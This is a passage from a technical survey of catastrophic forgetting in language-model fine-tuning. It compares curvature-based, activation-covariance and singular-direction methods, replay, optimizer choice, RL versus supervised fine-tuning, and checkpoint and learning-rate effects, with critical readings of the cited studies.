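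A relative version of critical sharpness takes d from the fine-tuning loss and is based on how large a step along d can be before the pretraining loss rises. Kalra and colleagues computed d on mixtures of pretraining web text and mathematics. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times higher for the web text than for the other tests. It fell as they added web text, and the curves for the different tests crossed at a web share of about 0.7. They interpret this crossing as the mixture that permits the largest learning rate without harming any one test.

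They then trained the model on a billion tokens at various mixtures and learning rates. Accuracy on GSM8K rose most with little web text and a high learning rate, but this lowered accuracy on MMLU. The best compromise was a web share of about 0.6 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, close to what the low-compute measurement had suggested.

That prediction is useful, but it does not show that the pretraining loss became flatter along the update. For a quadratic loss, the relative measure is dᵀH₁d divided by dᵀg₁, where H₁ and g₁ are the Hessian and gradient of the pretraining loss. Adding web text turns d toward g₁, which increases the divisor and lowers the measure even if the curvature stays the same. At an exact minimum of the pretraining loss, g₁ is zero and every step in a curved direction raises that loss, so η_c is zero and the measure is infinite. The measure therefore works better as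 a test of how far one can step safely than as an estimate of directional curvature.

### The Fisher matrix

The Fisher matrix F replaces second derivatives with products of first derivatives. Estimating it involves sampling a next token from the model's own probabilities for each context in some text, computing the gradient g of that token's log-probability, and averaging ggᵀ over many samples. F never has negative eigenvalues, which is one reason Lee and colleagues give for using it in place of the Hessian. For a finished update Δ, F doesn't need to be stored, because ΔᵀFΔ is the average of (gᵀΔ)².

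For next-token loss, F equals the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, so it equals the full Hessian when the residual is zero. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives a looser condition, that the model is near a local optimum. The empirical Fisher uses the tokens that occur in the text instead of sampled ones, which saves computation but can badly distort the curvature. The paper warns against treating it as the Hessian away from a local optimum.

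Suppose one weight sets the log-odds between two possible next tokens, and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.9 when its true frequency is 0.5. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix are both 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The empirical Fisher averages the squared gradients, 0.1² and 0.9², which each occur half the time. It comes to 0.41, most of which reflects steep gradients rather than curvature.

Storing F takes as much memory as storing H. The Kronecker-factored form makes it manageable one layer at a time. If a layer multiplies its input x by W, the gradient from one token is δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Each entry of F therefore averages the product of two input values and two output gradients. The approximation averages the pairs separately, as A = average of xxᵀ and G = average of δδᵀ. For a change ΔW in the layer, the curvature term becomes

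Tr(G ΔW A ΔWᵀ)

For the layer with 1,024 inputs and outputs, A and G together take about 8 megabytes instead of 4 terabytes.

This works well if input sizes and output gradients are nearly unrelated. If half of the tokens have a large input to the layer but no output gradient, and the other half have a gradient but no input, the true curvature is zero. But A and G are both positive, so the estimate is too. The method also assumes that the loss on one example doesn't depend on others in the batch. Lee and colleagues extended it to image networks where this assumption fails, but their version uses twice as much memory.

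### Which inputs the old text uses

Suppose we treat every output direction of a layer as equally important. G then drops out, and what is left depends only on the layer's inputs. Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*, derive the same penalty directly. Let X hold the layer's inputs on old text, with one column per token. Changing W by ΔW changes the outputs by ΔWX, and the sum of the squared changes is

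‖ΔWX‖² = Tr(ΔW XXᵀ ΔWᵀ) = Tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

where C = XXᵀ is the activation covariance. If C has eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … and eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, …, the penalty equals

μ₁‖ΔWu₁‖² + μ₂‖ΔWu₂‖² + …

An update is cheap if it responds only to input directions that old text seldom uses.

Computing C requires only forward passes. The formula for the output change is exact as long as the layer's inputs stay the same, but fine-tuning usually changes earlier layers too, which alters those inputs. The size of the output change also may not match its effect on the loss, because later layers can dampen a large change or amplify a small one. The penalty therefore measures the change in the layer's outputs, and it approximates the loss increase only to the extent that the two are correlated.

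### The dispute over singular directions

The option that takes the least compute uses no text. It decomposes each weight matrix and treats the principal singular directions as the sharp ones. This can fail, as a simple example shows. Suppose W multiplies one input by 10 and another by 1, and on old text the first input has a mean square of 0.01 and the second has a mean square of 4. The principal direction is the first. But a weight change of length 0.1 that acts only on the first input alters the output by a mean square of 0.0001, while the same change acting on the second alters it by 0.04, 400 times as much.

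The storage for the 8,192-by-3,072 matrix shows what each simplification saves.

| Stored for one matrix | Memory | Text needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | 2.5 petabytes | Like pretraining | Changes in curvature farther away |
| One Hessian–vector product | 100 megabytes | Like pretraining | Every other direction |
| 100 Lanczos directions in bfloat16 | 5 gigabytes | Like pretraining | Flatter eigenmodes |
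| A step direction, for critical sharpness | 100 megabytes | Like pretraining | The difference between slope and curvature |
| Kronecker-factored Fisher matrix | 306 megabytes | Like pretraining | The residual and input–gradient correlations |
| Activation covariance | 38 megabytes | Like pretraining | How outputs affect the loss |
| Top 768 singular directions on each side | 35 megabytes | None | How text uses the matrix |

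Researchers disagree about whether real models resemble the bad case. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a "strong overlap" between principal singular directions and the Fisher matrix. Pairing each of the top 768 output directions with each of the top 768 input directions gives a block that makes up roughly 5% of the matrix's dimensions. About 20% of the gradients' squared length fell inside this block.

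By this measure, the block holds 20% of the total curvature, compared with the 5% it would hold if gradients were spread evenly. The average curvature inside it is nearly five times that outside. But 80% of the total lies outside the block, so "strong" overstates the concentration. The diagnostic also uses the empirical Fisher, and covers only the query matrix of the first attention layer in each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. Attention layers use query matrices to work out which earlier tokens matter to the current one.

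Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, argue that the top singular directions mostly don't line up with any particular ability one might want to protect. They first specialized Qwen3-1.7B in translation between English and Chinese, then taught it COGS, a task of converting sentences into logical formulas, in two otherwise identical set-ups. One kept the main part of the update from acting on inputs along the top 100 input singular directions, and the other did the same for the top 16 eigenvectors of the activation covariance on translation text.

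They tracked perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on translations over five runs. It rose from 4.35 to 4.74 with no protection, to 4.86 with the singular directions protected, and to only 4.39 with the activation directions protected. Accuracy on COGS was about 99% in all three cases. In a second experiment, they tried to preserve arithmetic while teaching translation. GSM8K accuracy fell from 49.7% to 47.4% with no protection, to 47.1% with the singular directions protected, and to 48.8% with the activation directions protected.

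So using the singular directions worked no better than using none, at least for those abilities. The experiment compares results after training and doesn't measure any angles, so the misalignment is an inference. It also protects one ability at a time, and directions that matter little for translation could still matter for the average pretraining loss.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) sorted the singular values of each weight matrix in Pythia-410M, a small open model, into ten equal groups by size. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type. Removing the largest tenth greatly increased perplexity on book text for every type of matrix. But in the up- and down-projection matrices, which widen and narrow the signal between attention layers, removing the smallest tenth increased perplexity more than removing a group from the middle.

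This second result is stronger than it looks, because deleting the smallest tenth moves the weights less than deleting any other tenth. Deleting a component moves the weights by a distance equal to its singular value. If a shorter move does more harm, the loss must rise faster per unit of squared length in those directions. The damage from deleting the largest tenth is weak evidence about curvature, because that is also the longest move.

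Staats and colleagues also compared singular vectors with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, after subtracting the average input. In Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B, the top singular vectors of the query, key and value matrices aligned well with the directions in which activations varied most. The top singular vectors of the attention-output matrices mostly did not, and in several feed-forward matrices the singular vectors with the smallest singular values aligned too. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* therefore examined only one type of matrix, which is among the most favourable to its claim.

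The three results are compatible. Principal directions account for a disproportionate share of the sensitivity in some matrices, but much of it lies in other directions, and a single ability may depend on quite different ones. Principal directions are a reasonable fallback when there is no suitable text. With even a modest amount of text, the activation covariance is a better way to find sharp directions, and Kim and colleagues likewise argue against choosing directions from the weights alone.

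### When the pretraining data are missing

Every method except the singular value decomposition needs text like that used in pretraining. OLMo-2's developers released their pretraining text, but many developers publish only the weights. A common substitute is a single public dataset, such as NQ Open, a collection of factual questions. Such a sample can miss many of a layer's input directions, and any direction it misses will look safe to change. For a layer with 3,072 inputs, C needs at least 3,072 tokens to cover every direction.

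Kim and colleagues propose generating the text with the model itself. They prompt it with only the start-of-document marker and sample 2,000 passages of 128 to 512 tokens. Most come from the model's unaltered probabilities, and the rest use slightly narrower or broader sampling. They then remove duplicates and repetitive passages and run the remaining text back through the model to compute C.

Their theoretical argument is weak because the theorem shows only that some setting of the weights brings a model's distribution close to that of the pretraining text, not that any particular trained model has reached such a setting.

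Self-generated text simplifies curvature estimates. If the passages are sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, the model is the best possible predictor of them, so the average gradient is zero and the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix. However, ½ΔᵀHΔ then estimates how far the fine-tuned model's predictions depart from the original model's, so correcting an old mistake also increases it.

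The experimental evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, using C to restrain the update, and averaged its scores on nine unrelated tests.

| Source of text for C | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| NQ Open | 36.28 |
| Samples from a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model | 35.62 |
| Samples from the 1.7-billion-weight model itself | 35.98 |
| Samples from a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model | 36.54 |

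The model's own text did slightly worse than NQ Open. Only text from a larger related model did better, and that lead came entirely from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. NQ Open was marginally ahead on the other eight tests.

A separate experiment on Llama 2 7B further supports the idea. As Kim and colleagues loosened the restraint on the update, the model with C built from NQ Open kept its score on NQ Open but declined on two other tests of factual knowledge. With C built from generated text, all three scores held up more evenly. But they used 2,000 passages when they generated the text and only 256 examples when they used an existing dataset, so some of the broader protection may come from having more text.

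## Separating the direction of an update from its size

One fine-tuning run may do more damage than another because it moves the weights farther, or because it moves them in a direction where the pretraining loss curves more sharply. To separate these causes, we would compare how much the pretraining loss rises under two updates that have the same length and teach the new task equally well. None of the experiments below matches both length and learning. Some match only the size of the change, and others match only what the model learned.

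### What the amount of training predicts

The scaling laws of Kalajdzievski and of Bethune and colleagues predict forgetting well within a single training setup, even though they don't include the direction of the update. Kalajdzievski also found that forgetting under LoRA rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell, and concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights avoids the trade-off. If the dataset, optimizer and model family stay the same, researchers can fit such a law on short runs and use it to plan a longer one.

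The curvature account predicts this success too. If every run of a recipe moves the weights in similar directions, the directional curvature κ stays about the same, and the estimated rise ½‖Δ‖²κ depends only on the distance moved. If that distance grows as the square root of the number of steps, as it does when successive steps are unrelated, the estimated rise is proportional to the number of steps. If the distance grows more slowly, the rise follows a smaller power of the number of steps. A power law in steps would therefore fit well whether or not direction matters. Any effect of direction would show up only in the law's constants, which Bethune and colleagues had to refit for every kind of text.

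The effect of replay is harder to explain by the amount of new text alone. Bethune and colleagues found that a fine-tuning mix with 1% pretraining data was enough to keep the model from forgetting, as measured by pretraining loss. With 1% replay, the model still trains on almost as much new text as it would without replay over the same number of steps.

The quadratic estimate suggests why a small share of old data is enough. Once the weights have moved a distance cᵢ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, the old loss has a slope of λᵢcᵢ in that direction. If a share p of the training data is old, it pulls the weights back with strength pλᵢcᵢ, and they stop moving in that direction when this equals the pull of the new data. If the new data pulls with a constant strength of 0.01 and p = 1%, the weights stop after a distance of 0.01 along a direction of curvature 100, where the old loss has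 risen by only 0.005. Along a direction of curvature 0.01, they would stop only after a distance of 100, so in practice they move freely. A little old data can thus limit movement in the sharp directions while still letting the new task change the weights in the flat ones. This sketch assumes a constant pull, and Bethune and colleagues did not measure how replay changed the length or direction of their updates.

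### Deleting one direction from a finished update

A more direct test is to edit the update after training. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on documents stating new facts and tracked 422 old facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. In one set of runs, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. In another, they named the manufacturers of real products that the model did not know.

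At several points in training, the researchers took the update to each of the 112 weight matrices in the model's transformer blocks and subtracted its top singular component, the rank-one matrix that accounts for the largest share of the update. This component accounted for about 15% of the squared length of a typical update, and it need not resemble the top singular directions of the original weights. As a control, they subtracted a random rank-one matrix of the same length instead.

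| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, top removed | Old facts, random removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, top removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

The two edits move the weights by the same distance, but they leave updates of different lengths. Removing the top component leaves 85% of the update's squared length. A random matrix is almost perpendicular to the update, so subtracting it raises the squared length to about 115%. If direction made no difference, the estimated loss increase would be about 26% lower with the top component removed than with the random one removed. The effect on recall was much larger. With invented people at step 80, training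 had lowered recall by 59 points, and removing the top component restored 49 of them.

Recall counts a fact only when its score passes a threshold, so a modest change in a model's scores can bring back many facts at once. The loss on ordinary text is a better comparison, and Palit and colleagues measured it on a small sample of 64 passages. Fine-tuning raised this loss, and removing the top component of the update brought it back close to its original value. The quadratic estimate implies that cutting 15% of the squared length could not do this unless the loss was unusually sharp along the removed component or that component interacted strongly with the rest of the update. Palit and colleagues did not measure the curvature, so the sharpness is an inference. Shrinking the whole update to 92% of its length would also have been a useful test, because it cuts the squared length by the same 15%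 without changing the direction. The random control is less informative, because random changes to a large model's weights usually have little effect.

Because the top component also carries part of what the model has learned, the edit lowered recall at step 400 by 50 points on the invented people and 34 on the real products. Palit and colleagues tested whether the edit merely rewinds training. For the real products, they compared each edited model with the unedited model at the earlier point in training where it recalled the same share of new facts. When new-fact recall was 21%, 34% and 66%, the edited model recalled 88%, 88% and 79% of the old facts, against 81%, 73% and 72% for the unedited one. With learning held fixed, but not distance, the benefit shrinks to between 7 and 15 points. I would give these figures more weight than the larger ones in the table.

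They trace the effect to something that all the new facts share. In a small network built to show the mechanism, each fact links an input vector representing its subject to an answer, and all the input vectors have a component in common. The new answers all come from one half of the vocabulary, so while the network still gets them wrong, the corrections agree, and each step shifts the internal state of every fact, old or new, in the same direction. This shift favours the new answers over the old ones but barely changes how the old ones compare with each other. In a transformer trained on invented biographies, recall of the affected old facts fell to 12% at the worst point, but for 86% of them the right answer still ranked first among the answers that such facts use.

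Individual facts also fade more slowly, and this part of the damage behaves differently. In the small network, the drift of the old internal states relative to one another is approximately

√((1 − α)/d) × ‖ΔW⊥‖

where α is the common component's share of each input vector's squared length, d is the number of entries in that vector, and ΔW⊥ is the update without its shared part. Only the length of ΔW⊥ appears, because the parts of the old inputs that are specific to each fact point in random directions relative to it. A single run can thus contain damage that depends on direction and damage that depends almost entirely on distance.

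### Subspaces of equal dimension

Curvature can also determine the permitted directions before training starts. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) computes two Kronecker factors for each weight matrix, using data on which the model should keep its answers. One factor is the average outer product of the matrix's inputs with themselves, and the other is the same average for its output gradients. The method discards the leading eigenvectors that account for a set share γ of the sum of each factor's eigenvalues, then confines the update to the remaining input and output directions.

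Xiao and colleagues tested how the choice of directions affects unlearning, which means deliberately removing some of a model's knowledge while preserving the rest. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, and aimed to remove facts about a tenth of those authors from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They compared updates in their low-curvature subspace with updates in a high-curvature subspace and a random one of the same dimension, each at several learning rates. In the low-curvature subspace, higher learning rates removed the targeted facts more thoroughly while the score for remaining knowledge held up. In the other two, that score fell at the highest learning rate, and the targeted facts were still removed less thoroughly than in the low-curvature subspace.

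This rules out the number of trainable directions as the explanation, but not distance, because equal learning rates need not produce updates of equal length. A random subspace that keeps 90% of all dimensions also keeps, on average, 90% of the squared length of every sharp eigenvector. It therefore gives those directions little protection, which makes its poor result less surprising.

In a second experiment, Xiao and colleagues used a low-rank version of the method to vary direction and step size separately. At a fixed learning rate, the model's predictions on the retained data drifted less when more of the sharp directions were excluded. Raising the learning rate while excluding the same directions increased the drift. The quadratic estimate ranked the settings in the same order as the measured drift but underestimated its size, so it was more useful for comparing settings than for predicting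 the amount of damage.

### The optimizer that pretrained the model

An optimizer uses gradients to compute steps, and different optimizers step in different directions given the same gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps along the negative gradient. Adam rescales each weight's step so that most weights move by similar amounts. Muon, a newer method, works on a whole weight matrix at a time and makes the singular values of each step nearly equal.

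Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained one small GPT-2 model with Muon and another with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on eight billion tokens of web text each. They then fine-tuned both on mathematics, instructions and code with several optimizers and learning rates, saving checkpoints during each run. At equal loss on the new task, fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer always gave the lowest loss on the web text. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well, but their loss on the web text rose much more. On Llama 2 7B, full fine-tuning with AdamW, its pretraining optimizer, also gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than the other optimizers or LoRA.

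These comparisons fix the base model, the data and the amount learned. Liu and colleagues also scaled the steps of Muon and SGD so that a given learning rate gave each optimizer a similar step size. The final distance of the weights from their starting point can still differ greatly. A hundred steps of length 1 move the weights 100 units from the start if the steps all point the same way, but only 10 if the steps are perpendicular to one another.

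Adam limits the largest change to any single weight, while Muon limits how much the change to a matrix can stretch any input. Liu and colleagues argue that, over a whole pretraining run, these limits also shape the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Adam should favour activations with a small sum of absolute values, which tend to be sparse, meaning that most entries are close to zero. Muon should favour activations with a small overall length, which need not be sparse. In their models, layer inputs were sparser after pretraining with AdamW.

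They then estimate forgetting in a layer as half the average squared change in its outputs on old text, the same quantity that the activation covariance gives. When only a few inputs are active at a time, a weight update made up of many small entries, like Adam's, has little effect on the outputs. When activity is spread over many inputs, the effects of small entries can add up, and Muon's update is safer.

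*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) solves the case of a single linear layer learning one example, using a simplified form of each optimizer. Suppose the layer has two inputs, 3 and 1, and its output should rise by 1. The simplified Adam changes the two weights by 0.25 and 0.25, and the simplified Muon changes them by 0.3 and 0.1. Both solve the task, and the two updates have similar lengths, 0.35 and 0.32. On old text that uses only the first input, with a value of 1, Adam's solution changes the output by 0.25 and Muon's by 0.3. On old text that uses only the second input, also with a value of 1, Adam's changes the output by 0.25 and Muon's by 0.1. Which solution does less damage therefore depends on which inputs the old text uses.

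Liu and colleagues prove a more general version. Under their assumptions, a fine-tuning optimizer that limits inputs in the same way as the pretraining optimizer comes within a constant factor of the least possible forgetting for the same learning. The proof treats the Hessian as if it depended only on a layer's inputs. It also assumes that the activations closely follow the pattern each optimizer favours, which they admit may be a strong assumption. The proof does not cover SGD, whose steps are limited in a different way. SGD may have done poorly because a gradient is largest for the inputs that are most active on the new text. If the model also relies on those inputs for the old text, they are sharp directions, and SGD puts most of its step there.

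Qu and colleagues also found that models learned new data better when fine-tuned with the same optimizer used to pretrain them. They pretrained two models with 561 million weights, one with Muon and one with Adam, and fine-tuned each on Wikipedia text with both optimizers. For the model pretrained with Muon, fine-tuning reduced perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text to 71.6% of its starting value with Muon and 73.9% with Adam. For the model pretrained with Adam, the figures were 71.9% with Muon and 71.0% with Adam. These figures don't measure how much the models forgot of what they had learned in pretraining.

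In one experiment, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW, on mathematics lowered its average accuracy on five commonsense tests from 63.5% to 56.8% with Adam and to 55.4% with Muon. The model also learned less mathematics with Muon, scoring 57.4% on GSM8K compared with 61.7% with Adam, so the extra forgetting was not a result of extra learning.

But Muon also moved the weights farther. In the mathematics and code runs, the cosine distance between the old and new weights (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) was 5.6 to 7.4 times as large with Muon as with Adam. For small angles, this distance grows with the square of the angle, so Muon turned the weights roughly 2.4 to 2.7 times as far. If the directional curvature had been equal for both optimizers, the estimated rise in loss would also have been about 5.6 to 7.4 times as large with Muon, but the drop in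 commonsense accuracy was only 1.2 times as large.

Accuracy may not track loss, and the angle doesn't capture changes in the overall scale of the weights. Still, these figures are no evidence that Muon moved in a sharper direction. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on general instructions, Muon moved the weights less than Adam did, and the two performed about equally well. The mismatch is real, but in Llama 2 how far the weights moved could explain much of it. Liu and colleagues make a good argument that direction matters, but measuring the length and directional curvature of their finished updates would test it better.

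### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

*RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with SFT on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Both methods started from the same 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model and used the same prompts. Each had dozens of runs with different settings, and the reward contained no penalty for moving away from the base model. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the average score on six unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered it substantially. The comparison matches the methods on how much they learned, but not on the answers used for training or the length of the update.

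The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's predictions less. The paper measures this change by the KL divergence between the base model and the fine-tuned model on prompts from the new task. For each prompt, this is the logarithm of the ratio of the base model's probability for an answer to the fine-tuned model's, averaged over answers sampled from the base model. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability.

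Most of the evidence comes from a small image network that learned to classify clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different labelings were correct. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever method had trained it. For the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71%.

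In its most informative test, *RL's Razor* changed only the labels. Of all the correct ways to label the digits, it used the one closest in KL divergence to the base network's own predictions. A network trained by SFT on these labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. When SFT instead used the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning, it matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting earlier ones. Forgetting therefore depended more on what the network learned to output than on the training algorithm.

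For example, suppose a model asked for 2 + 2 gives "4" and "four" a probability of 0.3 each and spreads the rest over wrong answers. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer can raise both probabilities to 0.5. SFT on a teacher who always writes "four" pushes the probability of that answer toward 1. Both models are then always right. The KL divergence, taken from the new distribution to the old one so that it stays finite, is 0.51 after reinforcement learning and 1.20 after SFT.

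In the language-model experiments, where the answers came from mattered more than whether they included wrong ones. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that trained on both right and wrong answers from other sources behaved like SFT.

### How KL divergence relates to curvature

For a short update, the KL divergence has a quadratic form. It is zero when Δ is zero and can never be negative, so it has no slope there, and its second derivatives form the Fisher matrix:

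KL divergence ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

This has the same form as the estimate of forgetting but uses a different F, because F depends on the text it is computed on. *RL's Razor* measures the divergence on new-task prompts, which gives F_new. The rise in pretraining loss depends on the Hessian for old text, and F_old is the stand-in for that Hessian.

KL divergence on the new task and the rise in the old loss can rank the same updates in opposite order. With two weights, suppose F_old has curvature 100 along x and 1 along y, while F_new has 1 along x and 100 along y. A move of 0.1 along x gives a KL divergence of 0.005 on the new task and an estimated rise of 0.5 in the old loss. The same move along y gives a KL divergence of 0.5 and an estimated rise of 0.005. A low KL divergence on the new task therefore doesn't guarantee a small rise in the old loss unless the old and new text are sensitive to similar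 changes in the weights. This is plausible for language, because both kinds of text rely on much of the same grammar and many of the same internal features, but *RL's Razor* acknowledges that it has no mechanism for the correlation between KL divergence on the new task and forgetting.

One of its results also counts against the curvature account. In the small image network, the length of the update weighted by the Fisher matrix for the old task explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting. This measure is close to the quadratic estimate itself, yet it did no better than the spectral norm, which ignores the data. One possible reason is that a Fisher-weighted length usually treats each weight separately, so it misses the interactions between weights that matter when a valley in the loss doesn't line up with individual weights. The network also trained until it converged, so it may have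 moved beyond the range where a quadratic estimate holds. Either problem could explain the result even if the curvature account is right, but this simplified estimate still didn't predict forgetting well.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid sharp directions?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also start from KL divergence in *The Path Not Taken*, but they apply it to single steps. They show that a small step with a KL divergence of at most K has a Fisher-weighted length √(ΔᵀFΔ) of at most about √(2K). With K = 0.005, the weights can move about 0.01 along a direction of curvature 100, and about 1 along a direction of curvature 0.01. They argue that the structure of a pretrained model then steers reinforcement learning into the low-curvature directions.

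A limit on each step's KL divergence permits longer steps in flat directions but does not require the steps to be in those directions. A very short step in a sharp direction also satisfies it, as does a step of SFT at a low enough learning rate. The limit also applies to each step relative to the current model, so small steps can add up to a large change. If a hundred steps, each with a KL divergence of 0.0001, all point the same way, the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence for the whole update is 1.

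To see where the updates go, Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a stand-in for sharp directions. Principal weights are the largest entries of a weight matrix rebuilt from its principal singular directions alone. In models trained by reinforcement learning, the weights that changed overlapped with the principal weights less than chance would predict. SFT rotated the principal singular directions and altered the singular values more than reinforcement learning did. For Qwen3-14B, they compared SFT and reinforcement-learning versions with similar mathematics scores, so in that case the amount learned was roughly equal.

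Neither finding cleanly separates the update's direction from its size. The theorem Zhu and colleagues cite limits the rotation to the size of the update divided by a gap between singular values, so a small update can rotate a matrix only slightly, whatever its direction. The overlap figures also depend on the number format. In bfloat16, the smallest change that survives rounding is over a hundred times as large for a weight near 1 as for one near 0.01. Large weights will therefore appear unchanged more often, and principal weights tend to be large. Zhu and colleagues found an even lower overlap after leaving out principal weights of small magnitude, but rounding would also produce that result.

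Researchers tested whether the pretrained structure determines where the changes fall. They rotated or rearranged the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B without changing what the model computes. After training, the positions that changed in those layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only as much as expected by chance, while the positions in the other layers still matched. This shows that the positions depend on how the model stores its function, but not that the update avoids directions of high curvature, because rotating the coordinates also moves those directions.

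A more useful experiment trained only half the weights at a time. Reinforcement learning progressed more slowly when it trained the principal half than when it trained the other half, although the number of trained weights was the same. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning makes little use of principal weights, but the experiments did not measure how much the models forgot.

The two papers agree that training on a model's own answers tends to keep its predictions close to where they were, but they differ on what else to measure. *RL's Razor* measures the total change in predictions on the new task and finds that measures based on the weights predict forgetting poorly. Zhu and colleagues look at where the changes fall in the weight matrices. The SFT run with specially chosen labels is hard to reconcile with any account that treats reinforcement learning as essential, but that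 run might also have avoided the principal weights, which neither paper checks. KL divergence on the new prompts is a convenient warning sign when comparing two fine-tuned models because it requires no old data. KL divergence on old text measures the damage more directly, provided the sample covers the abilities one wants to keep.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study, describes one way in which direction could produce the gap. It considers a simple classifier with several correct ways to express each of two answers, and divides the weights into a part that chooses the answer and a part that chooses the wording. For any given prompt and model, SFT and reinforcement learning change the answer part in the same direction, and the reinforcement-learning step equals the SFT step multiplied by the probability of a correct answer. SFT also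 changes the wording part to copy the teacher's preferred wording, whereas reinforcement learning leaves that part at zero if the model starts with no preference.

This extra movement can change which of the two answers the model chooses. Liang and colleagues prove that, starting from a model that makes no mistakes on the old task, SFT causes errors on it over a finite stretch of training even though every example is correct, while reinforcement learning causes none. Shrinking the SFT step would not make the two updates equivalent, because a shorter step still includes some movement toward the teacher's wording. The proof requires that the new prompts differ on average from a neutral centre and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. It also uses exact averages where real reinforcement learning uses samples, and its starting model has no preferences about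 wording, unlike any pretrained language model.

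## Choosing a checkpoint and a learning rate

Anyone who fine-tunes a model chooses a checkpoint and a learning rate before adding any special method. The checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from some point in training, determines how sharply the pretraining loss curves around the starting point. The learning rate strongly influences how far the weights move from there.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

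The latest checkpoint usually has the best test scores before fine-tuning, but an earlier one can be better afterward. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* compares public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Before fine-tuning, the later checkpoints were better. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations meant to make models helpful and harmless, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower on instruction following and 2% lower on ARC than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. OLMo-7B showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens.

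These checkpoints also differ in their pretraining learning rate, which was falling during the run. To remove this difference, the researchers pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. Both random noise of a given size and fine-tuning at a given learning rate then raised perplexity on web text more in models pretrained for longer. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, the extra damage exceeded the gain from the extra text.

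The paper's theory explains this with a two-layer linear network, which learns the components of its task in order of size, largest first. Learning a component of size σ lowers the squared error by σ², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. If the network has d inputs and the noise has standard deviation γ in every weight, this sensitivity adds about 2dγ²σ to the error, so learning the component lowers the error after noise only if σ is larger than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.5. Learning a component of size 2 lowers the error after noise by 3, while learning one of size 0.1 raises it by 0.04. The network learns the small components last, so what it gains late in pretraining may be lost when its weights later change.

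A lower fine-tuning learning rate can compensate for a model's greater sensitivity if the model can still learn the task at that rate. Even when the researchers picked the best rate for the new task at each checkpoint, long pretraining eventually raised web-text perplexity after fine-tuning on four of six tasks.

### Why the end of pretraining matters

On a parabola with curvature a, plain gradient descent diverges once the learning rate η exceeds 2/a. During training at a constant rate, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hover there. The loss ½a(y)x² illustrates why the rise stops. It describes a valley with a level floor and walls that are steeper toward one end. Where a(y) exceeds 2/η, each step across the valley lands higher on the opposite wall. The walls also slope down toward the wider end, so these steps move the weights toward lower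 curvature until the bouncing dies down. A learning rate of 0.02 therefore holds the top eigenvalue near 100, while 0.002 allows it to reach 1,000.

Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining because this improves the final loss. It also raises the 2/η limit on sharpness, which lets the weights settle in sharper regions of the loss. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* looks for this effect in public checkpoints of five language models, using how much a model's predictions change after random noise as a proxy for sharpness. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their sharpness stayed level until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. Forgetting in SmolLM3 jumped at the same point.

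The paper calls this evidence correlational, since developers often change the mix of training text in the same final phase. The 2/η limit also comes from plain gradient descent on the full dataset, whereas language models train on small batches with Adam. The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation either, because the small models in the controlled experiment all finished at a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with longer pretraining. One possible reason is that the longest run processed 32 times as many tokens at low learning rates as the shortest.

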